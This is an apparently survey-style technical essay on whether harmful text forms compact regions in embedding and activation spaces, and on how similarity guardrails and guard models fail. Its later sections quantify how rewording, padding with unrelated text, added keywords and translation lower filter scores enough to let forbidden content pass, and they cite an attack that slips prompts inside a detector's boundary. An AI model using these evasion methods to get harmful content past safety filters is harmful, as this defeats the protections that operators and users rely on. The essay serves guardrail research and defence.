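- Red and blue points are linearly separable if one straight line has all the red points on one side and all the blue points on the other.

A deny list works well if the forbidden texts occupy a compact region, or a manageable number of compact clusters, with no permitted texts inside. Linear separability is a much weaker property. Suppose the red points lie along the line x = 1 and the blue points along x = −1, both running from y = −100 to y = 100. The line x = 0 separates them, but the smallest circle around the red points has a radius of 100 and also contains nearly all the blue ones.

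In more dimensions, the dividing line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane, and everything on one side of it is a half-space. A half-space has no far edge, so the hyperplane gives every point a label, however far the point is from all the examples.

The contrast is less sharp on a sphere. If every embedding u and the centre c have length 1, the cap rule cos(u, c) ≥ t is the same as c · u ≥ t, which describes a half-space. A linear classifier on such embeddings is therefore a cap whose centre and radius come from training. That centre may be far from any text. Suppose that harmful texts average (5, 3) and harmless ones average (5, 1). The cosine between the two averages is 0.94, so a cap centred on the harmful average must be very narrow to exclude the harmless one. A cap centred on (0, 1) can be much wider. The similarities between this centre and the two averages are 0.51 and 0.20,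 so a threshold of 0.35, which gives a radius of 70 degrees, separates them. But the centre is 59 degrees from the harmful average, so an operator who only writes example sentences is unlikely to find it.

Separability is also easy to achieve on texts already collected. A hyperplane in d dimensions can split almost any set of d + 1 points into any two groups, so 200 prompts in 1,000 dimensions are separable even if they are labeled harmful or harmless at random. Only results on new texts can therefore show whether the boundary tracks the concept.

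### Are concepts convex?

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, makes a serious argument in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) that ordinary concepts have simple shapes. He proposes that natural properties are convex regions of a space whose dimensions are perceived qualities. For colour, the dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. If two shades are red, so is every shade between them.

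Convexity would help explain how people learn a concept from a few examples, since a learner can fill in everything between them. It also follows from a simple account of categories. Suppose people have a typical red, a typical orange and so on, and name each shade after the nearest one. Under straight-line distance, the shades nearer to the typical red than to the typical orange form a half-space. The region for red is the overlap of several such half-spaces, one for each other color, and an overlap of half-spaces is always convex.

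Qiu and Li's detector, which compares a text with harmful and benign prototypes, divides its space in much the same way. If forbidden concepts were convex in an encoder's space, an operator could store examples from around the edge of a concept and know that everything between them was also forbidden.

Gärdenfors's convexity thesis may not apply to a guardrail. It covers natural properties, not every category that has a name, and it assumes a space whose dimensions match the qualities people perceive, while an encoder's dimensions come from its training. Also, the point halfway between two embeddings usually isn't the embedding of any text, so in practice convexity can only mean that no permitted text falls in the gaps between forbidden ones.

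The evidence on reversed instructions counts more clearly against compactness than against convexity. In Frias's audit, reversals usually scored closer to the original than full restatements did, so a cap around the original wide enough to contain a restatement would usually contain the reversal too. The forbidden region could still be convex, because the reversal might lie off to one side of the line between the original and the restatement, but such a region would be of little use to a guardrail limited to caps.

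### Is "harmful" a single concept?

Harmful content, the usual target of a guardrail, is a poor candidate for a natural property. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu et al., 2026) divides it into 15 categories and 57 subcategories, assembled from AI safety standards, AI companies' usage policies and earlier benchmarks. The list includes chemical weapons, suicide, market manipulation, spam, gambling and the reproduction of copyrighted text, which have little in common except that some organisation prohibits them. A text is harmful if it belongs to any one of the subcategories, so "harmful" is a disjunction.

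A union of convex regions is usually not convex. For example, a guardrail might forbid requests for the full text of a copyrighted thriller and requests for instructions to build a bomb. A request to summarise a thriller about a bomb shares a topic with both, but it is harmless.

This is a serious problem for a filter that stores a single centroid, but less so for a deny list. A deny list is itself a disjunction, because it blocks a text that is close to any of its examples, so an operator can store separate examples for weapons and for copyright. The remaining questions are whether each subcategory is compact and how many caps it needs. Open-set recognition theory addresses the second question.

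Categories that depend on context are harder to bound. *HarmProfile* defines graphic violence as gratuitous depiction "beyond legitimate narrative, educational, or journalistic purpose", and the purpose is often missing from the text. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in the same words. An encoder that receives only those words must return the same embedding for both, so no boundary of any shape can separate them. The operator can either supply the context to the filter or adopt a cruder rule that treats every such question alike.

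Still, a language model might form an internal representation of harm that all these categories share. Training it to refuse harmful requests of every kind could encourage this, as could training data in which different kinds of harmful text appear together. Several studies have looked for such a representation. Most measured the activations of language models, not the embeddings of the encoders that similarity guardrails use, so they provide only indirect evidence about guardrails.

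### A tight cluster that was probably punctuation

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, March 2026) gives the most striking report of compactness. Llorente-Saguer recorded a language model's activations at the last token of each of 200 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca-Cleaned collection. The reference axis was the direction along which these activations varied most. For any other prompt, the method measured the angle between its activation and this axis, then flagged angles that were unusual for ordinary prompts. The method needed no harmful examples, except that Llorente-Saguer used the test results to choose which layer to read.

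The harmful prompts were 520 instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set. Across six small models from the Qwen family, their angles had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 degrees, compared with 10 to 16 degrees for ordinary prompts. The method distinguished AdvBench from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964, and perfectly from the XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are safe.

A narrow range of angles does not by itself make a compact cluster. Oslo and Anchorage are at almost the same angle from the North Pole and thousands of kilometres apart. Points at a fixed angle from an axis form a ring, and in high dimensions a ring has an enormous amount of room. In one of the models, the harmful prompts averaged 1.80 radians, or 103 degrees, from the axis. If they had nothing else in common, the average cosine similarity between two of them would be

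cos²(1.80) ≈ 0.05

which is close to a right angle. The small spread is no more decisive. In 1,024 dimensions, the width of that model's activations, the angles between random directions and any fixed axis have a standard deviation of about 1/√1,024, or 0.03 radians. This matches the spread of the harmful prompts. The comparison with ordinary prompts is also lopsided, because the axis was chosen as the direction in which ordinary prompts vary most.

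In one variant, Llorente-Saguer fitted the normal range to harmful prompts instead, and new harmful prompts looked more unusual than ordinary prompts did. The paper concludes that the harmful set has no compact centre that carries over to new samples. It also suggests that AdvBench's prompts may give similar last-token activations because they share a narrow template.

An April follow-up, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), reports a simpler regularity: every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, while only about one in a thousand Alpaca prompts ends with any punctuation. A classifier that checked only the final character separated the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. The March method read the last token, which for an AdvBench prompt would have been the full stop. The April paper also reports that no XSTest prompts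 had end punctuation, which would explain the perfect score on that comparison.

The April experiments removed the punctuation, and the methods that used no harmful examples did much worse. Their AUROC, averaged over the test sources, was below 0.78 on each of twelve models. On the comparison between AdvBench and Alpaca, the fall was steeper:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| End punctuation | No removal mentioned | Removed |
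| Activation used | Last token | Highest value of each coordinate over all tokens |
| Reference axis | Direction of greatest variation among safe prompts | Average safe prompt |
| AUROC of the angle, AdvBench against Alpaca | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.64 |

Punctuation probably explains the tight cluster, but this isn't proven because, as the table shows, both the reference axis and the way of reading the activations changed at the same time. Rerunning the March method on prompts without end punctuation would settle the question, but neither paper reports doing so. The angle also still separated harmful prompts from XSTest's safe ones on two of the Qwen3.5 models, with an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.97.

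### Separation without enclosure

The same April paper provides good evidence that harmful prompts are close to linearly separable from harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to fit a direction w in the space of activations. The simplest version subtracts the two averages:

w = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Here μ_H is the average activation of the harmful prompts and μ_N that of the harmless ones. A new prompt with activation x scores x · w, and a threshold on this score defines a half-space. Adjusting w to rank as many training pairs correctly as possible gave an average AUROC of 0.982 over the twelve models.

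These scores come from prompts left out of the fitting. That matters because, with only 200 fitted prompts in spaces of 896 to 2,048 dimensions, separating the training set would not have been evidence of a real difference. The direction also worked on collections it had not been fitted to, with an average AUROC of about 0.96 for two other harmful collections against Alpaca and about 0.98 for the same two against XSTest. At a false-positive rate of 1%, though, the half-space contained only 80% of the harmful prompts.

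One of the fitted rules was a spherical cap, which flagged a prompt when the angle between the prompt's activation and a trained centre was too large. It reached an average AUROC of 0.962. The trained centre was on average only 21 degrees from the average safe prompt, which had performed poorly as a reference axis when no harmful examples were used. A cap can therefore separate these prompts well if it is fitted to labelled examples from both classes. A deny-list cap is instead always centred on the embedding of a forbidden example.

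When Llorente-Saguer removed the fitted direction from the activations of four models and trained a new one on what remained, the average AUROC fell to 0.60. A hyperplane could barely separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in the remaining thousand or so dimensions. The two groups resemble the parallel rows of red and blue points, with each group narrow in one direction and both spread out alike in the others.

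Even that picture depends on how the activations are read. On the four models trained to follow instructions, Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to the highest values over all tokens and another to the last token, using the same activations from the same layer. Both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but they were on average 73 degrees apart, not far from the 90 degrees expected of unrelated directions. Removing the last-token direction changed the AUROC of the all-token reading by at most 0.02.

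Different methods can therefore find different "harmful directions", and a boundary fitted to one of them is not necessarily the boundary of the concept. A direction may also work less well when the model changes. One fitted to the untuned version of Google's Gemma-3 caught 18% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate when applied to the instruction-trained version, while one fitted to the instruction-trained version caught 75%. All these tests used single, cleanly written English prompts, none of them designed to avoid detection.

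### Do different harms point the same way?

If "harmful" means belonging to any one of several kinds of harm, each kind might have its own direction in a model's activations. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 subcategories of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out data from the same collections.

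The 55 directions were nearly the same. In all but one of the model's 32 layers, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probes' weight vectors. If those vectors all had equal lengths and were equally far apart, any two would be within about 18 degrees of each other.

That could mean the model treats all harm alike, but the design leaves a duller possibility. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary Alpaca instructions. Any general difference between the harmful collection and Alpaca, including a difference in style, would push all 55 directions the same way. Other results in the paper favour caution:

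- The small differences between directions did not follow the kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues grouped the directions automatically and compared the result with the collection's own broad categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.0003.
- When they removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. The information that distinguished the two sets was not confined to one line.
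- On unfamiliar data, made up of harmful requests from HarmBench and school mathematics problems, average accuracy over the layers was 65%.

Probes that learn surface patterns, as those of Wang and colleagues did, would produce the same results. The second finding also differs from that of the April paper, in which removing one direction destroyed most of the signal. The two studies used different activations from different models, and the 73-degree gap shows how much that can matter. In both, the harmful prompts were easy to separate from ordinary ones, but neither study shows that the harmful prompts lie close together.

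### Drawing boxes around harmful text

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, drew explicit boundaries around harmful text and tested them. Their aim was to prove that a guardrail classifier flags everything in a harmful region, instead of only the texts someone has tried. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic content, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The last step of each classifier turns a text's activations x into a score between 0 and 1:

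f(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w and the number b come from training. The classifier flags a text when the score exceeds a threshold.

To define the harmful region, Kezins and colleagues collected activations for 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech. They rotated the axes to align with the directions in which these activations vary most, then drew a box from the lowest to the highest value on each axis. They also tried sorting the texts into clusters and drawing a separate box around each cluster.

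A box contains infinitely many points, but checking one is enough. Because σ always increases with z, the lowest score in the box occurs where z = w · x + b is lowest. Each coordinate contributes separately to z. The worst case therefore takes the lower limit lᵢ for every coordinate with a positive weight and the upper limit uᵢ for every coordinate with a negative one:

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

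If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise, it passes at least one of them.

Take four harmful texts in two dimensions, at (1, 2), (5, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3). The box around them runs from 1 to 5 horizontally and from 1 to 3 vertically. Let w = (1, 2), b = −4 and the threshold be 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0. The four texts have z values of 1, 5, 1 and 5, so the classifier flags them all. But both weights are positive, so the worst point is the lower-left corner, (1, 1), where

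z_min = 1 + 2 − 4 = −1

and the score is 0.27. The classifier would pass a text at that corner, and the box fails the test even though none of the four texts is there.

Every box in the study failed, with one box or several, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds. Kezins and colleagues did not show that any text maps to the worst-case points. They say such a point cannot be turned back into text, because one vector compresses the whole passage.

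The worst corner of a high-dimensional box is also very atypical. If the activations had 4,096 independent coordinates with equal spread and weights of equal size, the most extreme value of each coordinate among 10,000 texts would be nearly four standard deviations from its average. At the worst corner, every coordinate takes its most damaging extreme at once, which would put z about 250 of its own standard deviations below average. Real activations are less regular than this, but a failure at such a corner is weak evidence of failure on texts that people might write.

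Each classifier missed some of the 10,000 harmful texts. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. A single box drawn around all 10,000 texts contains these misses, so it was bound to fail whatever its corners scored.

The boxes' coverage of new texts is more useful for judging compactness. Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and held out another 100 for testing. A single box contained 83% of the held-out texts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Using several boxes reduced GPT-2's figure to about 61% and raised Llama's to at most 28%. The paper attributes Llama's result to widely dispersed harmful activations.

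Dimension alone could account for much of it. A new text from the same source falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones on a given axis only if it sets a new record there, which has a probability of 2/9,901. To be inside the box, it must avoid setting a record on every axis. For d independent axes, the chance is

(1 − 2/9,901)ᵈ

For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the formula gives 86% and the measured figure is 83%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096, the formula gives 44% and the measured figure is 23%. GPT-2's result is about what a well-behaved source would produce. Llama's is lower than the formula's, but fitting 4,096 axes to 9,900 texts also makes the box tighter around those texts than around new ones. The 23% is therefore better evidence that a box is a poor container in 4,096 dimensions than that the texts are scattered.

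Results with a softer shape, a Gaussian mixture, support this reading. The mixture describes the harmful activations as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, and a text counts as inside if the density at its position is high enough. With clouds aligned to the axes, the mixture contained up to 97% of the held-out harmful texts for Llama. Coverage of new texts from one source can therefore be high even where a box fails, although the wider clouds also let in more harmless texts.

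The mixture also replaces the all-or-nothing test with a probability. If x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then z is Gaussian with mean w · μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. In the two-dimensional example, a Gaussian fitted to the four texts has mean (3, 2) and variances of 2 and 0.5, so z has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. This gives a 93% certificate, the probability that z exceeds 0, even though the box test failed for the same classifier and texts.

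| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful share flagged, Gaussian model | Harmful test texts flagged | Harmless test texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

The lower thresholds for BERT and GPT-2 were set to catch every harmful text in a test set of 100, but they cause many false alarms. The BERT classifier with the 100% certificate flags 59% of harmless texts. The certificates also depend on how well the bell-shaped clouds fit the data. At BERT's higher threshold, the model based on these clouds predicts that the classifier flags 55% of harmful texts, but it flagged 86% of the test set.

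In guardrail terms, such a certificate is a claim about bounding a source. It covers the kind of hate speech found in ToxiGen, to the extent that the Gaussian model is accurate. Kezins and colleagues note that no certificate covers kinds of harm missing from the original texts, such as help with self-harm.

### Some harms are tighter than others

Some forbidden subjects may occupy more compact regions than others. Ma and colleagues had 23 language models write harmful material in many categories, collected more than 80,000 validated items, and mapped their embeddings in two dimensions. Most categories formed recognisable clusters. Those for hate, privacy violations and sexual content were tight and well separated, while those for fraud and illicit activity were more spread out and partly overlapped with other categories.

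If the pattern holds, an operator would need fewer examples to cover hate speech than to cover fraud, which can take the form of an invoice, a love letter or a job offer. But the map is weak evidence. It uses t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but distorts sizes and distances, so a cluster that looks tight may not be. The map also has no separate set of permitted texts, and a tight cluster of hateful statements doesn't help a guardrail if quotations, court reports and counter-arguments lie inside it.

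The same project shows that a category can appear bounded because one model has largely stopped producing new topics. Ma and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash write more than 5,000 items of hate speech about protected groups, with instructions to keep finding new angles. New topics appeared quickly at first but had levelled off by about 3,000 items. Another model then proposed 100 topics outside the set, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced valid items on all 100. A deny list built from the first 3,000 items might have covered most of what that model wrote without suggested topics, but the category included more topics than those items covered.

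### Can training make a region compact?

An encoder's designers can also try to give its embeddings the shape that a boundary needs. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyPE, a detector for harmful prompts to image generators. HyPE draws one boundary around safe prompts and classifies anything outside it as harmful, so harmful prompts need not resemble one another.

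HyPE works in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A circle of radius 5 has a circumference of 31 on flat paper and 466 in a standard hyperbolic plane. This suits hierarchies, where each general idea branches into many specific ones. In HyPE, the extra room allows safe prompts to stay near the centre while harmful ones spread out in many directions further away.

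The boundary is a version of an older method that finds the smallest ball containing most of a set of examples. HyPE fixes the centre at the origin of the space, c₀, and learns only the radius R, by minimising

½R² + (1/(nν)) Σᵢ max(0, d(pᵢ, c₀) − R)

The first term favours a small ball. The second penalises each of the n safe training prompts pᵢ by how far it lies outside the ball. Here d is hyperbolic distance, and the constant ν sets the balance between the two terms. Because the centre is fixed at the origin, the trained rule depends only on a prompt's distance from it, whereas cosine similarity depends only on the prompt's direction.

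On test prompts from ViSU, which also supplied its safe training prompts, HyPE caught 98% of harmful prompts, and 98% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. On three other collections, it caught 99%, 66% and 93% of harmful prompts, but about a third of the prompts it flagged in the last one were safe. It also passed 99% of ordinary picture captions.

These results do not show that safe prompts are naturally compact. Maljkovic and colleagues fitted HyPE's radius to safe prompts alone, but they used an existing encoder whose training on pairs of safe and unsafe examples had already separated the two. The compact region was therefore partly a product of those unsafe examples, and it may not exclude kinds of harm that were missing from them.

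The researchers also tested HyPE against an attacker who knew the encoder, the centre and the radius, and searched for prompts that stayed close to a harmful target while moving inside the ball. As the attacker put more weight on getting inside, the share of prompts that HyPE caught fell from 99% to 12%. Many of the prompts that got through had lost much of their harmful meaning, so the 12% catch rate overstates how easily a harmful request could cross the boundary.

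## How do rewording, padding and cancellation change the score?

Rewording, padding and cancellation can move a text's embedding out of the blocked region while keeping its forbidden content. Rewording expresses that content in different words. Padding surrounds it with unrelated text, and cancellation adds text whose embedding points away from the stored example.

Suppose a book club runs a chatbot that must not reveal the ending of a mystery novel, and the chatbot's deny list contains "The butler stole the painting."

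### Rewording

A member who writes "It was the manservant who made off with the canvas" reveals the same ending in other words. Suppose an idealised encoder represents a sentence's meaning in the first coordinate of its embedding and its choice of words in the other two. The stored sentence is at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the reworded one is at (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.6 blocks the reworded sentence, but one with a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. If the meaning coordinate were 0.9 in both embeddings, the similarity would be 0.81 and both guardrails would block it. Because the score also depends on wording, a reversed sentence can keep a high score.

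Small changes also accumulate, so each retelling of the spoiler can be close to the previous one while the last is outside the cap around the original. Suppose each retelling turns the embedding by 20 degrees, which is a similarity of 0.94 to the version before. After two retellings, the angle from the original can be as large as 40 degrees, a similarity of 0.77. If the turns are in unrelated directions, the cosines multiply, and the similarity falls to 0.78 after four retellings.

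### How often do paraphrases change a verdict?

The best measurements of the effect of rewording come from guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. That training should help them handle paraphrases better than a fixed similarity threshold does.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models. A small language model answered prompts from ToxiGen, the hate-speech collection, and then paraphrased each answer. The same model discarded the paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning. Each guard gives an answer a safety score from 0 to 1 and labels it safe above 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos counted the answers for which at least one paraphrase received the opposite label:

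| Guard's score for the original answer | Answers with a flipped paraphrase, range over six guards |
|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe (0.25 or lower) | 36% to 75% |
| Ambiguous | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently safe (0.75 or higher) | 0.06% to 0.80% |

Rewording therefore mostly reduced coverage. It often let a confidently unsafe answer pass, but rarely caused a false alarm on a confidently safe one.

The exact rates for unsafe answers are uncertain because they probably rest on few cases: 35.71% matches 5 out of 14, and 53.12% matches 17 out of 32. The rates also grow with the number of paraphrases, since an answer counts if even one paraphrase changes its label. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of changing the label, about 40% of answers would count after ten paraphrases.

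Some flips may have been correct. On a standard set of human-rated sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs the judging model accepted met the cut-off for close similarity. The share should be higher among deliberate paraphrases, but in one published example "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which no longer excludes authorised visitors. Other flips were clearly mistakes. One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, although both are refusals.

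### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give every paraphrase of an answer the same target score. When they used the average of the paraphrases' scores as the target, verdicts became very consistent, but the guards drifted towards labelling everything safe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate test with human labels, fell slightly.

Their preferred target depends on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few score as much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. Using this target cut the average flip rate from 28–51% to 7–25%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards.

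A guard can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate, since one that gave every text the same label would never flip. The smaller version of ShieldGemma ended with the lowest flip rate, 6.5%, but classified only 49% of the BeaverTails answers correctly.

The improvement partly carried over to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell for all six guards, from 20–85% to 17–37%. Flips among confidently safe answers rose for three of them, in one case from 19% to 27%. These results cover only natural variation in wording. Pinneri and Louizos leave the harder case, in which someone keeps trying new wordings until one passes, to future work.

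The operator of a similarity filter can train the encoder to place paraphrases close together, or store several wordings of each example. Storing the manservant sentence would add a cap around it, but that cap would also cover some permitted text, perhaps "The manservant carried the canvas upstairs".

### Padding

Now suppose that the member puts the spoiler, word for word, in the middle of a long message about soup. Imagine an encoder that gives a text the average of its parts' embeddings, weighted by length. The spoiler's embedding c equals the stored example, and the soup text's embedding n is at a right angle to it. Both have length 1. If the spoiler makes up a share a of the message, the message's embedding is ac + (1 − a)n. Its dot product with c is a, and its length follows from Pythagoras, so

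score = a / √(a² + (1 − a)²)

The score is 0.95 when the spoiler makes up three-quarters of the message, 0.71 at a half, 0.32 at a quarter and 0.11 at a tenth. At a threshold of 0.8, the message passes if the spoiler makes up less than 57% of it.

Even an exact copy of a stored example can therefore pass if it is padded. Rewording lowers the score further. If a reworded spoiler scores 0.8 on its own, and the soup text is at a right angle to both the spoiler and the stored example, a message that is half soup scores 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57.

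The formula treats all the padding as a single vector of length 1. Padding on several subjects partly averages itself out. If the spoiler is one of four equal parts, all at right angles to each other, the score is 0.50 instead of 0.32. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove the general relation. For k parts with an average pairwise similarity of r, the average similarity between the whole text and its parts is

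√((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

The more the parts of a text differ, the less the whole resembles any of them. The proof of this assumes an encoder that averages. Gao and colleagues tested a real encoder, bge-large, by joining groups of ten sentences from research abstracts and embedding each group as one text. Some groups were consecutive sentences and others were random. The more the ten sentences differed, the further the embedding of the whole text was from theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This confirms the direction of the effect, but a rank correlation compares only order, so it cannot confirm the formula's values.

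### Position and length

A better check on the values comes from Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*. They inserted placeholder Latin into documents and measured each altered document's similarity to the original. When the insertion amounted to 20% of the total, the averaging formula would give about 0.97, assuming that the Latin is at a right angle to the document. The measured values depended on where the insertion was and on how the encoder represents the order of words:

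| How the encoder represents position | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A separate vector for each position | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| A rotation that depends on position | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| A penalty on links between distant words | 0.981 | 0.999 |

For the first two kinds of encoder, the formula's value is close for text added at the end but much too high for text added at the start, because these encoders give early text more weight. Lee and colleagues suspect this comes from training, since developers cut overlong training texts at the end and encoders are therefore trained more on early positions. Some of the figures for text added at the end may also be high because the researchers cut documents that exceeded an encoder's limit, and words beyond the limit can't affect the embedding.

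*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same tendency in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one collection, the similarity between a full text and its beginning was 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end.

Unrelated texts are often not at right angles, either. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, embedded comments from two political forums on Reddit with three encoders. The average similarity of two random comments ranged from 0.111 to 0.924. If padding has a similarity of r to the stored example, a text that is half padding scores √((1 + r)/2) under averaging. The last column converts that score to Kim and colleagues' normalised similarity, on which a random pair scores 0:

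| Encoder | Random pair (measured) | Half padding (derived) | Half padding, rescaled (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

A padded text keeps a high raw score with DeBERTa, but this does not help the filter catch it, because the threshold would have to be well above 0.924 to let ordinary text through. On the rescaled measure, padding lowers the score by about the same amount with all three encoders.

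Length can shift this baseline. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to lengths from 10 to 150 words and measured the average similarity between comments at each length. It rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE and from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet. With BGE, a threshold tuned on short messages could therefore produce more false alarms on long ones. The evidence is indirect, because Liu and Shu compared comments of equal length and a guardrail usually compares a long text with a short example. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined one encoder and found that length had no material effect on cosine similarity. Because the effect differs between encoders, an operator has to test the one in use.

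Mixing in different content disrupts similarity matching more than length alone does. When Gao and colleagues repeated each sentence in a collection up to ten times, the nearest neighbour of a test sentence almost always stayed the same. When they joined each sentence to different ones instead, the nearest neighbour stayed the same in only about 70% of cases, and in fewer as the joined texts grew longer.

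### Added keywords and a change of language

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi tested how added words affect an allow-list guardrail in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*. The guardrail should let a Japanese chatbot answer questions about export controls (the rules on selling sensitive technology abroad) and refuse all others. One version compares each query with the centroid of 86 genuine questions. The other is a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the hyperplane with the widest gap between two groups. The researchers trained it on the same 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones.

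They then put one to five random export-control terms in front of off-topic questions. With an allow list, added text causes a mistake by raising the score. An off-topic question at a right angle to the centroid scores 0. If half of the text consists of terms whose similarity to the centroid is 0.6, and the terms are at a right angle to the question, averaging gives 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.42. The measured refusal rates on 336 off-topic questions were:

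| Encoder | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | Classifier, 1 term | Classifier, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese–English Sentence-BERT | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| Japanese BERT | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |

For four of the five encoders in this table, the classifier refused more of the questions than the centroid did at every number of terms. Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid resists added keywords better than the classifier, but in this table that is true only of the last encoder.

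The researchers' explanation is that genuine questions form a tight cluster, so any addition, even of relevant terms, moves a query away from it. That may be true for bge-multilingual-gemma2, but the results for the other encoders show the opposite. Alternatively, this encoder's threshold may have been strict enough to refuse many genuine questions too. The researchers chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the training questions, and new questions usually lie further from a centroid than the ones that formed it. They measured only refusals of off-topic questions, so it is unknown how many genuine questions were refused.

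Translation is an extreme rewording that can leave no words in common with the original. Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 off-topic questions into English without adding terms. The centroid refused between 79% and 100% of them, depending on the encoder, and the classifier refused at least 97%.

These rates don't show that the encoders matched meanings across languages. An allow list built from Japanese text would refuse everything in English if its encoder placed the two languages far apart, and the encoder trained only on Japanese reached 100%. A test with genuine export-control questions in English would distinguish between the two explanations. A gap between languages would weaken a deny list, because a translated copy of a forbidden example would fall outside every cap.

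### Padding and guard models

Guard models also miss more unsafe passages when there is more neutral text around them. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed unsafe passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard models and settings. On average, the guards caught 76% of the unsafe texts when the total length was 256 words and 25% when it was 32,768 words. The share of safe texts they passed hardly changed.

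Chen and colleagues separated dilution from length by filling the same space with copies of the unsafe passage instead of padding. The share caught then fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution explains most of the loss caused by padding. When they tested six of the guards with conversations, computer code or Chinese text as the padding, the share caught fell by 33 to 41 points, similar to the drop with the original padding.

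The guards did much better than averaging would suggest. When the unsafe passage made up less than 0.5% of the input, the formula gives a score of about 0.005 or less, yet the guards caught roughly a third of these texts. A language model can attend to some words more than others when it produces a verdict. In the six guards that Chen and colleagues examined closely, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five as the text grew 128 times longer. Padding on a related subject also hurt slightly less than random padding, as the geometry predicts for text that is not at a right angle.

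Padding can happen without any intention to evade a filter, because many assistants retrieve documents and put them next to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful questions, adding harmless Wikipedia passages in this way. The verdict changed for 11% of questions on average, and 72% of those changes were from correct to wrong. When the guards judged answers instead, 8% of verdicts changed.

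A single passage caused most of the changes, and ten passages caused only a few more. The researchers infer that the amount of added text is probably not the main cause. Dilution could still play a part, because each passage has at least 1,000 characters, so the first one alone may be several times longer than the question.

### Scoring chunks separately

The usual defence against padding is to score each chunk of a text separately, as Arize's guard does. A 40-word spoiler makes up 5% of an 800-word message, so under averaging the whole message scores 0.05. If the filter cuts the message into 20 chunks of 40 words, one chunk may contain only the spoiler and score 1. In the worst case, the spoiler is split evenly between two chunks and fills half of each. The highest-scoring chunk then scores 0.71, provided that half the spoiler still points in the same direction as the whole.

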